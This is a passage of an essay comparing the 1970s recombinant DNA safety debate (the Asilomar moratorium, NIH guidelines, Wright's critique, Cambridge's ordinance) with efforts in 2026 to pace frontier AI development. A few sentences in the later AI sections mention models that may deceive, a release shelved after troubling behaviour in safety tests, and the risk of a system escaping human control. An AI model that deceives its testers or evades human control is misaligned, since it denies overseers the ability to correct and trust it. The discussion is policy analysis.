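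Scientists then held three meetings on the question. Specialists in gut bacteria met in Bethesda, Maryland, in August 1976. Participants at a larger workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. In January 1978, American and European virologists met in Ascot, England, and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in K-12 was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself.

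Some of this evidence was old. Singer had already noted in her 1976 summary that K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy bowel. She also mentioned that in one case someone swallowed a hundred billion particles of lambda, a virus used to carry DNA into bacteria, and none turned up in the faeces. Part of what changed between 1975 and 1977 was who advised the NIH.

Other evidence came from the discovery in 1977 that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches of DNA, called introns, that the cell must cut out of its working copy of the gene before it can make the protein. Because bacteria cannot do this, a typical gene taken straight from a mouse chromosome would not produce its normal protein in *E. coli*. This made shotgun cloning of mammalian DNA look much safer.

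The NIH also ran a direct test, the Rowe-Martin study. Its scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. Opponents sued to block the study, but in March 1978 a federal court refused to stop it. The main result, published in 1979, was reassuring. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not catch the virus.

The safety record has supported the scientists since then. Talbot wrote that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. In the decades since, there have been no reports of harm to the public from this kind of laboratory cloning. A small or delayed harm might have escaped notice, especially after the NIH stopped registering most experiments in November 1980, but people would have noticed an epidemic, which was what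 they had feared most.

### Wright's reply

Wright answers this account in her other 1986 paper, *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?*, published in *Social Studies of Science*. She argues that scientists produced the consensus selectively, while much remained uncertain.

The way news of the Falmouth workshop spread gives her some support. Sherwood Gorbach, who edited its proceedings, sent Fredrickson a summary on 14 July 1977. On 22 July a Senate committee issued its report on the main bill to regulate the research, and on 24 July the *New York Times* ran an item headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The proceedings did not appear until May 1978, so while the bills were pending, members of Congress could learn the experts' conclusions but could not easily check how the experts had reached them or where they had disagreed.

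The consensus was also narrower than the policy later based on it. It concerned whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, which was only one of the possible hazards, and other bacteria or very large cultures raised different questions. K-12 was acceptable under the 1976 guidelines on the assumption that an accident would spill a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria, but a factory would grow vastly more. Introns were no reassurance about commercial products either, because Genentech's synthetic somatostatin gene had none, so bacteria could make the hormone from it. The evidence was therefore strongest for ordinary academic cloning and weakest for industrial production.

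The timing of the NIH's actions also supports Wright's account. The first big relaxation took effect on 2 January 1979, but the agency did not propose a programme to assess the risks until that April. Talbot says risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes. That may be true of the later revisions, but the programme came too late for the first one, which relied mainly on expert judgement.

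Limoges and colleagues list Wright's paper among accounts that portray scientists as having conflicts of interest and cynically manipulating the public. They consider that picture as simplistic as the opposite one, in which rational scientists face an irrational public. The criticism seems a little unfair to Wright, because her theory of power allows a group to narrow a debate without any member being cynical. Virologists and bacteriologists may have answered the questions they knew how to answer, and officials may then have treated those answers as more general than they were.

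Wright's argument that experts chose the reassuring evidence because it served their interests does not explain why they turned out to be right about K-12. They may have been lucky, but it is more likely that specialists in infection had good reasons for their view before anyone had tested it thoroughly. The scientists' own explanation is also incomplete, because evidence that K-12 was harmless could justify lower containment in universities but not making the same rules binding on universities and optional for companies.

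### Britain and Cambridge

Britain and the United States had the same evidence but regulated differently, which suggests that evidence alone did not determine policy. Britain set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in 1976 and gave seats to trade unions representing laboratory workers. The American committee had no such members. Fredrickson compared the British method to common law because the group built up its rules case by case, while the Americans wrote a long code. According to Singer, Britain banned no experiments outright but defined the lower levels of physical containment somewhat more strictly than the United States did.

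Wright's book argues that the unions' presence helped keep British policy different from American policy between 1976 and 1978. After that, worries about international competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged. The early difference is good evidence for her view, since British and American biologists were reading the same research. The convergence is harder to interpret because the scientific case for looser rules had also grown stronger by 1978.

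Competition could create the pressure to loosen the rules that Wright describes. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that two European groups had gained about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while American rules prohibited it. The Office called the evidence of such disadvantages scanty, but industry lobbyists would need only a few examples to make their case. The NIH's files include a 1981 paper on large-scale production by the Confederation of British Industry.

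Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, bear on a different part of the argument, the idea that industry needed loose rules. In the summer of 1976 the city council held hearings on research at Harvard and MIT. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*, Singer and Mark Ptashne defended the research, and Jonathan King, George Wald and Ruth Hubbard opposed it. The council asked for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council made the recommendations law in February.

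Cambridge's ordinance also covered private laboratories, something Congress never managed to do. Companies came anyway, and Scheffler found that the local rules even helped them, probably in part because a firm that obeyed a clear law had less to fear from its neighbours. Binding rules therefore did not have to drive the industry away, despite what its lobbyists said in Washington. But Cambridge had based its ordinance on the NIH guidelines, and firms there may have found it easy to follow because the NIH kept relaxing them. The city's experience therefore doesn't show how the industry would have fared under the stricter rules of 1976.

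### Whether the order of events fits

The advisory committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977, when Genentech was nine months old. The committee's first draft came out that September, before any company had announced a human hormone made by bacteria. The investment boom came even later, so it cannot have caused the first loosening of the rules.

Hopes of commercial use could have contributed to the loosening of the rules, because those hopes predated the rules and established drug companies were lobbying by 1976. But academic biologists had a more immediate motive for wanting them loosened, which did not depend on money. Fredrickson recalled how much they resented needing the NIH's approval for every change to a project.

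Commerce probably mattered more from 1979, when the advisory committee started to review industrial production. In April 1980 the NIH published recommendations for large cultures, which included appointing a safety officer. That September the committee stopped asking companies for details of their containment equipment and left each company's safety committee to decide whether its plant met the standard. Genentech sold its first shares to the public the following month.

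## What the history is used to argue about AI

Writers on AI often bring up the Asilomar conference, but they rarely discuss the business history in Wright's 1986 article, and hardly any of them mention the article itself. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of large language models across academic disciplines, lists it among more than 1,100 references. It is probably there as background, since it appears with general works on biotechnology, including one on human insulin. No work on AI governance seems to cite the article. Ben Green, who draws on Wright most directly, uses a later essay, "Legitimating Genetic Engineering" (2001).

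The comparison goes back at least ten years. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers on the risks of superintelligent machines, cited a 2015 study by Grace of the parallels with Asilomar. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, which led to the 23 "Asilomar AI Principles".

### Asilomar as a precedent for restraint

On the favourable reading of Asilomar, scientists saw a possible danger, stopped, and agreed on rules before anyone got hurt. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies this reading to AI. It argues that AI researchers lose political influence when they split into camps, and cites Asilomar as a case where a research community came together to set shared standards.

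Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a case of restraint that worked. Abiri disputes the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race, arguing that a lead gained that way does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that clear rules can attract investment. Asilomar is poor evidence for that, because there was hardly any gene-splicing industry to invest in at the time. The Boston area is better evidence, since Scheffler shows that biotechnology firms and their backers there welcomed predictable rules, although academics resented local regulation. The number of local laws kept growing even as fear of the hazard faded.

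Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious use of the precedent in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and monitor those above 10²². It would also prohibit some research, and they cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept such a prohibition.

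That is a modest claim and the history supports it. But the moratorium covered two types of experiment and lasted seven months, whereas the treaty would stop a whole line of research, potentially for decades. The biologists also imposed the pause on themselves, so a closer precedent for a treaty between governments is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organized Asilomar, while states organized the convention.

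### Asilomar as a way of keeping control

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, takes the critical reading of Asilomar largely from Wright. In this account, calls for public participation in genetic engineering frightened the biologists, who narrowed the agenda and called the problem technical to keep control of it. Green quotes Wright as saying that "Self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar". On this view, scientists who gave up nothing would have invited outside regulation.

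Green thinks technology companies use ethics in the same way. One example is the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI should not cross, but industry representatives removed them.

The parallel is good but incomplete, because it leaves out commercialization, the subject of Wright's 1986 article. Most of the biologists at Asilomar were protecting their freedom to do research, and few had money at stake yet. A company that defines AI safety for itself also has sales to protect, so it has a stronger motive to keep outsiders away. But calling a problem technical isn't always an evasion. The danger of an epidemic from *E. coli*, for example, was a technical question that specialists could answer.

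*CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing, similarly argues that scientists at Asilomar narrowed the questions to the risks they knew best and so shaped the kinds of regulation that society could consider. *Scientific slop*, a paper on generative AI in genomics, comes closest to Wright's argument about commerce. It states that most of the Asilomar restrictions disappeared within a decade "as competitive pressures mounted", and that today's voluntary guidelines on AI repeat the mistake. The timing is about right, but competition does not fully explain the change, since the NIH began to revise its rules before the investment boom.

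Historians have recently shown more interest in the 1976 hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, organized a fiftieth-anniversary summit at Asilomar in 2025 and published an essay on Cambridge in *Science* in 2026. Its title, "Recombining Representation", plays on a protest sign from the hearing, "No recombination without representation!" In Rice's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, Campos says that readers of this history "might have AI going through their heads", and that people weigh the promise and risks of new technologies in familiar ways.

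Cambridge is a more useful precedent than Asilomar for anyone who wants the public to have a say in AI, since a board of ordinary citizens wrote the rules and the industry still flourished. But it would be hard to copy. Cambridge residents feared laboratories inside the city limits, which the council could regulate. A city has no such control over an AI model that a company trains elsewhere, even if residents use it.

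### How the two cases compare

The NIH could enforce its safety rules because it paid for much of the research. No funder has that power over the leading AI companies, which get their money from sales and private investment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion in its first public sale of shares, completed in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Like the drug companies in 1976, the main AI developers are not bound by a funder's rules, which makes restraint harder.

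The expense of AI also makes it easier to monitor, because a leading model needs thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count, whereas a biologist could splice genes with a few enzymes and a common bacterium. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts Asilomar as a precedent for self-regulation but warns that AI systems that produce new knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. It recommends controlling access to computing power rather than to algorithms and data, because those are easy to copy.

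In 1974 Paul Berg's panel had to appeal to scientists everywhere and could not check on them, though it had the help of a close-knit profession. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped shape the guidelines in both the United States and Western Europe. Far fewer organizations can train a leading AI model, which could make agreement easier, but they have more to lose by waiting than a biologist who might miss a discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

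*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also argues that countries would keep adding computing power during a pause, so the longer it lasted, the faster a country that secretly broke it could reach the point where everyone had stopped. In the paper's worked example, which assumes a 12-month window for the leading country, voluntary cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for a five-year pause. The biologists' pause lasted seven months, well within such a limit, and cheating did not get easier as it went on.

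AI company employees seem to understand this problem. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Like Berg's panel in the moratorium letter, they were warning about their own field. But they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI, rather than asking colleagues to stop any work, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

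The two cases differ most in whether there was already a product to sell. When the moratorium began, the first drug made by gene splicing was eight years away, and a pause threatened scientists' chance to be first with a discovery more than their income. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company had an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It needs better models to sell to meet those commitments, which makes restraint much harder. Still, it can postpone its next model and keep selling the current ones, so a pause need not stop its income. The draft treaty relies on the same distinction, since it would leave existing AI applications in use.

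Biologists could also test part of what they feared, as the NIH did in its mouse study. The result remained useful because the laboratory strain stayed much the same. AI companies can test a model for deception or for skill at cyberattacks, but they have to test each new model because it may behave differently. They also cannot safely stage the worst case, a system that escapes human control. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

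A pause in AI development is harder to start when nobody can say which result would end it, and companies may reasonably fear that it will never end. But companies would also have trouble producing evidence as reassuring as the biologists' evidence about *E. coli*, so an honest regulator would have less reason to relax the rules.

### Restraint by AI companies in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began his career as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom" and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

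The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model, and to improve alignment, which means getting the model to act as people intend. These aims resemble the physical and biological containment in the NIH guidelines.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the project's model slightly understates the effect. The two judgements are compatible because six weeks matter to a company that wants to release a model before its rivals, but much of the progress towards dangerous capabilities comes from Anthropic's other research, which continues.

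Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one. Lifland's group expects more from this. It estimates that if the company kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay full automation by about two months.

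OpenAI had already given up a planned release. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, the company had expected to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. The setback seems to have been fairly small, since by 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models.

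Both companies already had an enormous commercial stake when they held back. A simple reading of Wright, in which restraint gives way once researchers acquire such a stake, would not predict this. A more careful reading could allow for it, because restraint may itself be good business. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits and rivals then copy those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying in front Anthropic also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though one day's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

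This more careful reading can explain anything if it counts both selling a model and withholding it as evidence of commercial interest. Testing it requires a case in which a company clearly loses more through restraint than it gains in reputation, and neither of the 2026 decisions is obviously such a case.

The first test of this restraint will come in January. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Extending it while a competitor was releasing a better model would be strong evidence that the restraint is more than a convenient gap in the schedule. Resuming on time would prove little unless the company published the standard it had set and the results. It would also help to know how Anthropic used its computers during the delay. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)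 asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training as usual. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they may be able to find out.

It will take longer to see whether the companies keep their standards when growth slows or a rival lowers its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is pessimistic, because the companies define safety, test themselves and interpret the results, and each has a market incentive to follow when another weakens its standards. An agreement between them would reduce that incentive. The Next Web reported that on the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

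State laws now bind large AI developers directly, whereas the NIH guidelines never bound private companies. According to the trade publication The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster, California has since January 2026 required published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, New York will start requiring reports of critical incidents within 72 hours in January 2027, and Illinois will start requiring annual independent audits in 2028. None of these laws requires a company to delay a model, but outsiders could use the reports and audits to check whether it is keeping its promises.
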